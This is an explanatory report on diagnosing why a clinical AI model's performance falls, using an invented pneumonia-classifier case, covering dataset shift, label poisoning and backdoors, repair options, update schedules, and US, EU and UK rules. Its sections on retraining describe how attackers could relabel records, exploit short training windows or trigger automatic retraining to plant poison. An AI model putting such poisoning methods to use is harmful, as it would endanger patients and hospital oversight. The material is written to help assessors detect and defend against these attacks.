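The hospital group in this case and its numbers are invented. On 1 March, the group replaces version 1 of its pneumonia classifier with version 2, retrained on newer chest X-rays. Over the next three months, version 2 flags 124 of 200 patients aged 75 and over who have confirmed pneumonia, a sensitivity of 62%. In the three months before, version 1 flagged 160 of 200, or 80%. Sensitivity for younger patients has not changed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

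Radiologists start reading every older patient's X-ray without waiting for the model. Staff also run version 1 on all the older patients' X-rays taken since March, and a radiologist rereads those that version 1 flags but version 2 cleared. If the retraining is at fault, this should find most of the patients it harmed, without anyone rereading every image.

The retraining is the most obvious possible cause, but the geriatric wards also got a new portable scanner in the same week. So staff run both versions of the model on both sets of images, and a panel checks the labels of the 2,000 older patients with pneumonia in the training data. The table shows what they would find under each of four possible causes.

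| | New scanner | New labelling software | Inherited bias | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 on images since March | 62% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Version 2 on images from before March | 80% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Where the extra misses occur | On the new scanner | On all scanners | On all scanners | On all scanners |
| False "no finding" labels among the 2,000 | 40 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
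| Source of most false labels | No pattern | X-rays since a software update | One partner clinic, over eight years | All sites and years |
| False labels that the old software corrects from the reports | 0 | 460 | 0 | 460 |
| False labels that were correct in the oldest backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 460 |

The first two rows distinguish scanner problems from training-data problems. A new scanner affects the images for every version of the model, while false labels harm only the version trained on them. In the inherited-bias case, radiologists at the partner clinic had long failed to report pneumonia in frail patients, and version 2 was the first to train on the clinic's images. Neither the old software nor a backup can correct those labels, so someone has to read the X-rays again.

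This comparison works only if the 200 test patients have independently confirmed diagnoses. If the group scored both versions against labels from the faulty software, version 2 could look better than version 1 because it had learned that software's mistakes.

The evidence may also be insufficient to identify the cause. Suppose the false labels are spread across all sites and years, and the old software corrects 460 of them, but the oldest backup already contains the errors and the access logs from that period have expired. Either a faulty clean-up script or a saboteur could have produced the errors.

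The group does not have the evidence to accuse anyone, but it can still repair the model, because it can use the reports to correct most of the labels, no matter who changed them. It should also restrict who can edit labels, which has little downside even if nobody tampered with them.

### When several causes act together

The scanner change and the retraining could both have lowered the score. Suppose version 1 scores 80% on the old images and 74% on the new ones, while version 2 scores 76% on the old images and 62% on the new ones. The scanner change alone then lowers the score by 6 percentage points and the retraining alone by 4, but together they lower it by 18. How much of the drop is attributed to each depends on which change comes first in the calculation.

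| Order of the changes | Points lost to the scanner | Points lost to the retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner first | 6 | 12 |
| Retraining first | 14 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result fairly. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to divide a fall in performance among changes in the data. The invented hospital could measure every combination because it had kept both versions and both sets of images. Usually some combinations never occurred, such as the new scanner with the old way of labelling, so the paper's method estimates them by weighting existing patients differently.

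Estimates of this kind are still rough. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues applied the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans (*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, 2025). Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. They scored the models by the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's.

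| What the team changed | Loss attributed to annotation | Loss attributed to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the method attributed most of the loss to the correct cause. But the spread is larger than the average in every cell, so a single comparison could easily point to the wrong cause. The method also attributed part of the loss to image acquisition when only the annotator was meant to change. The team suggests that the annotators may have labelled different cases. The team has not yet tested the method on artificial data where each cause's true share of the loss is known.

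Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to determine how much each change in the data contributes to a drop in a model's performance. In their example, a sepsis model prompts early treatment, which may simultaneously change the patients' condition, the tests doctors order, and the relation between inputs and outcome.

A simpler division may be enough to choose a repair. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's drop in performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. If changed inputs account for most of the drop, giving more weight to the old records that resemble today's patients may help. If the relation has changed, the old outcomes are a poor guide and the hospital needs new labels.

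The cause can also lie in hospital policy. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model that failed at a new hospital. Researchers diagrammed how the variables influence one another and traced the failure to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care. Their review also describes H-LLM, a system in which a language model proposes causes and repairs. In tests on health care and finance data, H-LLM raised fewer false drift alarms than older methods. Staff would still have to check its proposals against service logs and backups.

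### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Cause it suits | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Serious harm from an unknown cause | Staff lose the correct alerts too |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that the last retraining introduced | The old version may suit current patients less well, or contain the same poison |
| Move the threshold | A change that raised or lowered all the scores | If the ranking of patients has worsened, catching more cases brings many more false alarms |
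| Recalibrate | An outcome that has become rarer or more common | A correct overall average can hide errors in one group |
| Fine-tune locally | A site or scanner that differs from the training data | The model can get worse at other sites or forget rare conditions |
| Retrain | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | The model learns from any false, planted or treatment-altered labels |
| Remove suspect data and retrain | Poisoning or known labelling errors | Genuine but unusual patients disappear from the data |

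In the invented case, returning to version 1 would fix any labelling fault, inherited bias or poisoning introduced during retraining. It would not help with images from the new scanner, because version 1 also scores 62% on them.

Moving the threshold suits cases like the mammography software update that tripled a screening model's recalls. Rotalinti and colleagues say this kind of drift requires new thresholds for the new software version. Moving the threshold also changes how many patients the model flags, so staff need to reset any monitor that tracks alerts.

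Recalibration changes the probabilities but leaves the rest of the model alone. The usual formula is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where staff estimate a and b from recent patients with known outcomes. Often they set b to 1 and estimate only a, the intercept. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, predicted an average of 7.6% deaths in 2011 when 2.8% of patients died. Setting a to −1 would turn a prediction of 7.6% into 2.9%, and one of 20% into 8%. As long as b is positive, patients keep the same order, so recalibration cannot help a model that ranks sick patients below healthy ones. In the invented case, it would raise the risks of younger patients along with those of older ones, unless staff recalibrated for each group separately.

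Recalibration often works as well as a more extensive repair. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating was better than none, and that refitting the whole model never did better than recalibrating it. Refitting often needed much more data to match recalibration, because it has more parameters to estimate.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports a similar result for COVID-19 models. After every 500 new patients, the team checked each model on the latest 2,000 and updated it if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. For the main 28-day model, every updating method reduced the gap by about 10 points, and all gave similar AUROCs. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as estimating both numbers.

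Updating a model can make it worse when nothing has changed. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were less well calibrated than the original model. Each update fits some of the chance variation in recent outcomes. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, also warn that routine updating can add variability. They recommend the simplest update that corrects the observed drift, and found that changing the intercept was more reliable than refitting when few recent outcomes were available. All four studies concern risk scores, so they offer little guidance on an X-ray network that misreads images from a new scanner.

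Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local data, often changing only its last layer. In the Toronto study of seven hospitals, Subasri and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for each type of hospital, academic or community, improved results at six of them. At the seventh, the best model was trained without data from one of the other hospitals. The more community hospital data they used in fine-tuning, the worse the model did at academic hospitals. A hospital group that shares one model should therefore test a local repair at every site before installing it everywhere.

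Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Abtahi cites research on backdoors designed to survive it. Repeating the training without the poisoned records is safer, provided the hospital can find them and starts from a clean pretrained model. Where possible, correcting a record is better than deleting it. In the invented case, deleting the 500 mislabelled X-rays would remove a quarter of the older patients with pneumonia, the group on which the model already performs worst.

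### When to update: the Toronto experiment

Subasri and colleagues also tested when to update their model. They replayed records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day. In periodic updating, the model trained on new data at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. In shift-triggered updating, it trained only when the detector found a change in the data, using either data from the most recent 7 to 270 days or all data collected so far.

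Shift-triggered updating performed better than updating at fixed intervals. The best detector settings used 1,000 hospital encounters per test and a p-value threshold of 0.01. The best schedule probably used the most recent 120 days of data, with a 60-day delay before outcome labels arrived. The article describes it as updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days, but the team tried no fixed interval longer than 60 days. Training for longer at each update caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier data.

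The article reports that during the pandemic, shift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model that was never updated (p = 0.007). That gain is hard to believe. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the article gives the original model AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 in five diagnostic groups on data from 2019 and 2020. The decimal point may be misplaced, because a gain of 0.044 would be close to the 0.04 the team gained by training on all seven hospitals. The result is some evidence that updating helped, but 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of the benefit elsewhere. The team also seems to have chosen the settings on the same records it used to measure the gain, which would inflate the result.

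Training on recent data may be riskier once a model influences care. Guan and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care records in which repeated updates increased false positives even though AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. This need not contradict the Toronto result, because that model ran on old records and so could not affect the outcomes it later trained on.

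### Retraining lets in poison as well as new patients

Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date, but each round is another chance for poisoned records to enter the training data. A frozen model is not exposed to new poisoned records, but it keeps the effects of any it has already learned from and grows less accurate as patients and practice change. Retraining also helps hide an attack. In Abtahi's hypothetical attack on a radiology archive, staff overlook the new errors because they expect a model to behave a little differently after an update.

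Training only on recent data makes an attack on one patient group much easier. Suppose a hospital sees two older patients with pneumonia a day, and an attacker relabels 60 of them as healthy. Those 60 are 25% of the 240 cases in a 120-day training window, but 0.8% of the 7,300 in a ten-year archive. A longer history offers less protection against a backdoor, which depends more on the number of poisoned records than on their share. A longer history also keeps the poisoned records in every later training set until someone finds them.

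If a model retrains automatically whenever a detector finds dataset shift, someone who can alter live records could set off the detector and so choose when the model retrains. This risk is theoretical, and a hospital can avoid it by having an alarm start an investigation rather than an update.

Recalibration reduces the conflict because it changes only one or two numbers. Those numbers cannot store a trigger, so poisoned records cannot plant a new backdoor through them. False labels can still distort the result. If 100 of the latest 2,000 patients died and an attacker relabels half of those deaths as survivals, recalibration will roughly halve everyone's predicted odds of death. But an error that affects every patient is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

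Training only on records that the model already predicts correctly may exclude poisoned records, but it may also exclude records that show how patients have changed. Subasri and colleagues tested this method for choosing training data, though not as a defence against poisoning, and it worked less well than using every record.

Quarantine keeps new records out of training for a set period while staff compare them with backups, count labels by source and look for unusual edits. If the 60 days in the Toronto schedule was a delay, the model did well with data about two months old, so a quarantine of that length might reduce accuracy only slightly. The study did not test whether a delay stops attacks, and a delay is useless unless someone checks the records.

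A fixed trusted test set holds cases with independently confirmed labels, stored where the people and software that handle training data cannot change them. The hospital scores every new version of the model on this set before release, separately for each patient group. With 200 older pneumonia patients in such a set, the invented hospital would have seen version 2's 62% before any patient was affected, unless the new scanner was the cause, because a fixed set contains no images from a scanner bought later. The hospital therefore also needs a recent sample, which Ma and colleagues recommend reserving before any update. Neither set is likely to reveal a backdoor.

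In a staged release, the new version first runs silently beside the old one, then goes live in one department. Reviewers can concentrate on the X-rays where the two versions disagree. In the invented case, assume that the retraining is at fault and that version 2 misses 18% of older pneumonia patients whom version 1 catches, while catching none that version 1 misses. Ten such disagreements would occur after about 56 patients with pneumonia, or 25 days. If the versions were equally good, version 1 would be right in all ten only about once in 1,000 times. Abtahi recommends staged deployment but does not test it.

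Comparing several models may also help distinguish shift from poisoning. Abtahi suggests a rule for this, which is untested. If models with different designs agree with one another but differ from their older versions, medicine or the patients have probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from the rest, that model is worth investigating.

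## What regulators require and what hospitals do

The law requires few of the safeguards described so far. Most binding rules apply to medical device manufacturers and cover safety or cybersecurity in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more specific advice on AI in guidance, which manufacturers don't have to follow if they meet the legal requirements another way. The table shows the status of the main rules and documents in October 2026. Regulators usually call dataset shift after deployment "drift".

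| Rule or document | Status | Dataset shift | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quality management regulation | Binding on manufacturers | Covered by general duties | Covered by general duties |
| US section 524B, on connected devices | Binding on manufacturers | No | Indirectly, as a security risk |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, not binding | No | Indirectly |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | Final, not binding; plans are optional | Yes, by allowing planned updates | Only if the plan includes checks on new data |
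| FDA guidance on the AI life cycle, January 2025 | Draft | Yes | Named |
| FDA request for comment on real-world performance, September 2025 | Questions only | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet in application for medical devices | Partly | Named |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law, but not yet in application for medical devices | Yes | Only if it affects measured performance |
| British post-market surveillance regulations | Binding on manufacturers since June 2025 | Covered by general duties | No |

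### Binding rules in the United States

The US quality management regulation requires manufacturers to validate their software, manage risks, handle complaints and correct faults. Its current version took effect on 2 February 2026. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds duties for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company applying to sell one must submit a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. Neither law sets specific duties for training data.

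FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these duties, and it applies to devices that contain AI. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reissued the guidance in February mainly to update references to the quality regulation, so it isn't a new policy on AI. The guidance recommends a threat model, which is an analysis of how someone could attack the device and what would stop them. The analysis should include risks from suppliers and updates, and a poisoned dataset from a supplier is one such risk. But a manufacturer could produce a detailed threat model that considers only software, and a list of software components does not show which datasets trained the model.

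FDA advises manufacturers to judge security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents don't reliably predict attacks. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss data poisoning just because nobody has confirmed a case in a clinical system.

### FDA guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat and defines it as "deliberate injections of inauthentic or maliciously modified data", according to the National Law Review. The guidance also covers monitoring for drift after a device goes on sale, according to *AI as health care* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

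This guidance still appears to be a draft. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to issue a final version. An FDA agenda put the guidance on the "B-list", the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include guidance on AI.

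The draft already seems to affect how the FDA reviews devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about data poisoning and related matters, even for devices with a USB port and no internet connection. The firm links the increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognized report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices from the standards body AAMI. The firm advises companies on FDA submissions, so its account is informed, but it gives no count of the questions. An assessor can still reasonably ask a manufacturer what questions the FDA raised about poisoning and how the manufacturer answered them.

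A predetermined change control plan makes it easier to repair a model affected by dataset shift. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it may make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

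Such a plan can also let poisoned data in faster, because each authorized retraining may add new records without a new FDA review. Most backdoored models would pass if the plan required testing only overall accuracy. An assessor should therefore check whether the plan covers the source of new training data as well as the new model's test score.

Neither the FDA's request for comment on real-world performance nor its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI creates any duties. The discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the paper, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of sampled outputs, according to Mintz's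 *FDA In Flux* (2026). This would make monitoring more important, and the exchange would be a poor one if the monitoring didn't happen.

### Models that the FDA does not regulate

Some clinical models are not medical devices under US law, so none of these duties apply to them. Decision-support software is excluded only if it meets four criteria. Two of these are that it must not analyse medical images, so a chest X-ray classifier remains a device, and that it must support a clinician's decision without issuing a specific directive.

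The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria in January 2026. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the agency no longer discusses how automated the software is or how urgent the decision is, either of which could previously have made software a device. It also says that software is a device if it analyzes a "pattern", but that routine vital signs generally don't count as one. A risk score based on hospital records is therefore more likely to fall outside the rules than an X-ray classifier, though its status depends on the details.

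In the same week, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Dolin and colleagues had cited that document as evidence that the agency expects statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. Their statistical argument doesn't depend on the guidance, but an assessor can no longer cite it as current.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a specific framework for models built and used in academic medical centres, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). This is a proposal, so for now an assessor of an in-house model may have only the hospital's own policies to check it against.

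### The EU and the United Kingdom

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components. If a system keeps learning in use, its makers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Neither article sets a detection rate, a sample size or a limit on how far performance may fall.

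Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply to them directly, so an assessor should check whether that proposal has become law. The EU's separate medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

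Great Britain has required similar surveillance since June 2025, under its general medical device regulations. UK device law also requires developers to show that a device performs as intended throughout its life, as Rotalinti and colleagues explain. Their review, which the UK regulator hosted, gives non-binding advice on assessing drift.

### What public records show about monitoring

Dolin and colleagues say that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment, citing *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024). That review examined FDA documents for 692 devices and found that about 62 of them (9.0%) reported a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which is narrower than a surveillance plan. A manufacturer could monitor its device by other means, or have a plan that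 the public documents omit, so the figure doesn't show that 91% of devices go unmonitored. It is good evidence that buyers can seldom learn about monitoring from public documents.

Other basic information is often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers all AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Many of the devices' summaries lacked the study design, the patients' demographics or any assessment of bias. Of the devices, 5.2% had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower rates than for other devices that took the same regulatory route.

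Those low rates are weak evidence of safety. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but a doctor may never find out that a classifier missed a pneumonia, or may put the miss down to a hard case. The existing reports also lack the details needed to find a cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found nothing in the FDA's adverse-event database about risks from a model's training and validation data, such as whether the data represented the patients. A search there for biased or poisoned training data would therefore find little even if the problem were common.

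### What hospitals report doing

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites 2024 figures from a national sample of US hospitals. Of these hospitals, 58.1% monitored their models after installing them, but most of those that did had no continuous way to detect drift. The review also says that a majority did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, although the figure it gives is 47.4%. The sample may have included hospitals without any AI, in which case the share of AI users that monitor their models is higher than 58.1%. The figures therefore can't show whether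 practice improved between 2023 and 2024.

Hospitals report all of this themselves, and a single test at installation may be enough for a hospital to answer yes. An assessor also needs to know how many patients the test included, which the answer doesn't show. A hospital could truthfully report testing for bias even if it had too few cases from minority groups to detect a serious fall in sensitivity.

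### Who is responsible for what

The FDA says manufacturers must watch for security risks in their devices, hospitals should protect their networks, and both are responsible for measures that keep patients safe. Under its cybersecurity guidance, a manufacturer should pass a risk to the hospital only after assessing and explaining it. By the same logic, a manufacturer that expects hospitals to watch for dataset shift should tell them which measure to watch and what result should worry them.

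The EU AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the maker's instructions, report risks, and ensure that the input data they control suit the system's purpose. Hospitals will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. They would benefit from keeping them longer, because six months is too short to investigate a slow decline in performance or an old poisoning attack.

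The main practical difficulty is that neither side usually has everything it needs to find a fault. The table shows the typical situation when a hospital buys a model.

| Evidence | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, labels and their access logs | Yes | No |
| Earlier versions of the model | Yes | Rarely |
| Recent inputs and predictions | Only if the hospital sends them | Yes |
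| Outcomes of the hospital's patients | Only if the hospital sends them | Yes, often late |
| Scanner and laboratory change logs | No | Yes |

In the invented case of the pneumonia classifier, the hospital group had the old version and the training labels to check. A hospital that had bought the model could have noticed the fall in sensitivity, but it would not have had the old version or the labels. The manufacturer would have had the labels, but would not have known there was a problem without the hospital's images and confirmed diagnoses.

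If the manufacturer built its product on another company's foundation model, it may be unable to answer a hospital's questions about the original training data. Mintz lists limited visibility into such models among the risks in the FDA's discussion paper.

Contracts can close part of this gap. The hospital can agree to send labelled cases, and the manufacturer to run earlier versions on them within a set number of days. Pooling cases across hospitals can also speed up detection. A hospital with one pneumonia patient a day needs more than three months to collect the 109 cases, while twenty such hospitals together would need less than a week. Pooling helps only if the fall affects all of them. If only one hospital had changed its scanner, the pooled figure would hide the problem, so the manufacturer should also report results for each hospital.

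FDA guidance describes source code escrow, in which an independent third party keeps a copy of the code. Escrow can protect a hospital if the manufacturer closes or stops supporting the product. The same arrangement could cover model versions and training data records, although the guidance does not propose this.

### Documents to ask for

An assessor can learn most from documents that staff produced while doing the work. The following cover both dataset shift and poisoning:

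1. **Training data description.** It should list the hospitals, dates, scanners and patient groups, the number of positive and negative cases from each, and how staff or software assigned the labels.
2. **Validation results.** These should include hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate scores and case counts for each site, scanner and patient group.
3. **Report of a silent run at this hospital.** It should give the number of patients who had the condition as well as the AUROC.
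4. **Monitoring plan.** It should name the measures, the largest tolerable fall, the number of cases needed to detect it, the expected rate of false alarms and the person who receives an alarm.
5. **Monitoring results and alarm log.** Results should be broken down by period, because an average can hide a bad month. The log should show what staff did about each alarm, including the false ones.
6. **Version history and change control plan.** Each version needs its release date, the data added, and its score on a trusted test set.
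7. **Threat model.** It should cover training data, labelling, outside datasets, pretrained models and retraining. If it discusses only networks and software, nobody has assessed poisoning.
8. **Provenance records.** These include file hashes, logs of label changes, the results of any poison screening and the age of the oldest backup.
9. **Contract between manufacturer and hospital.** It should state who monitors what, who must tell whom about a change, and how soon each side must supply evidence.
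10. **Incident and rollback plan.** The assessor should ask when staff last restored an earlier version and how long it took.

Hospitals and manufacturers can write monitoring plans that nobody follows. One way to check is to pick a past change with a known date, such as a new scanner, and ask for the monitoring results from the weeks around it. If the monitor was running, staff should be able to produce those results, even if it raised no alarm.
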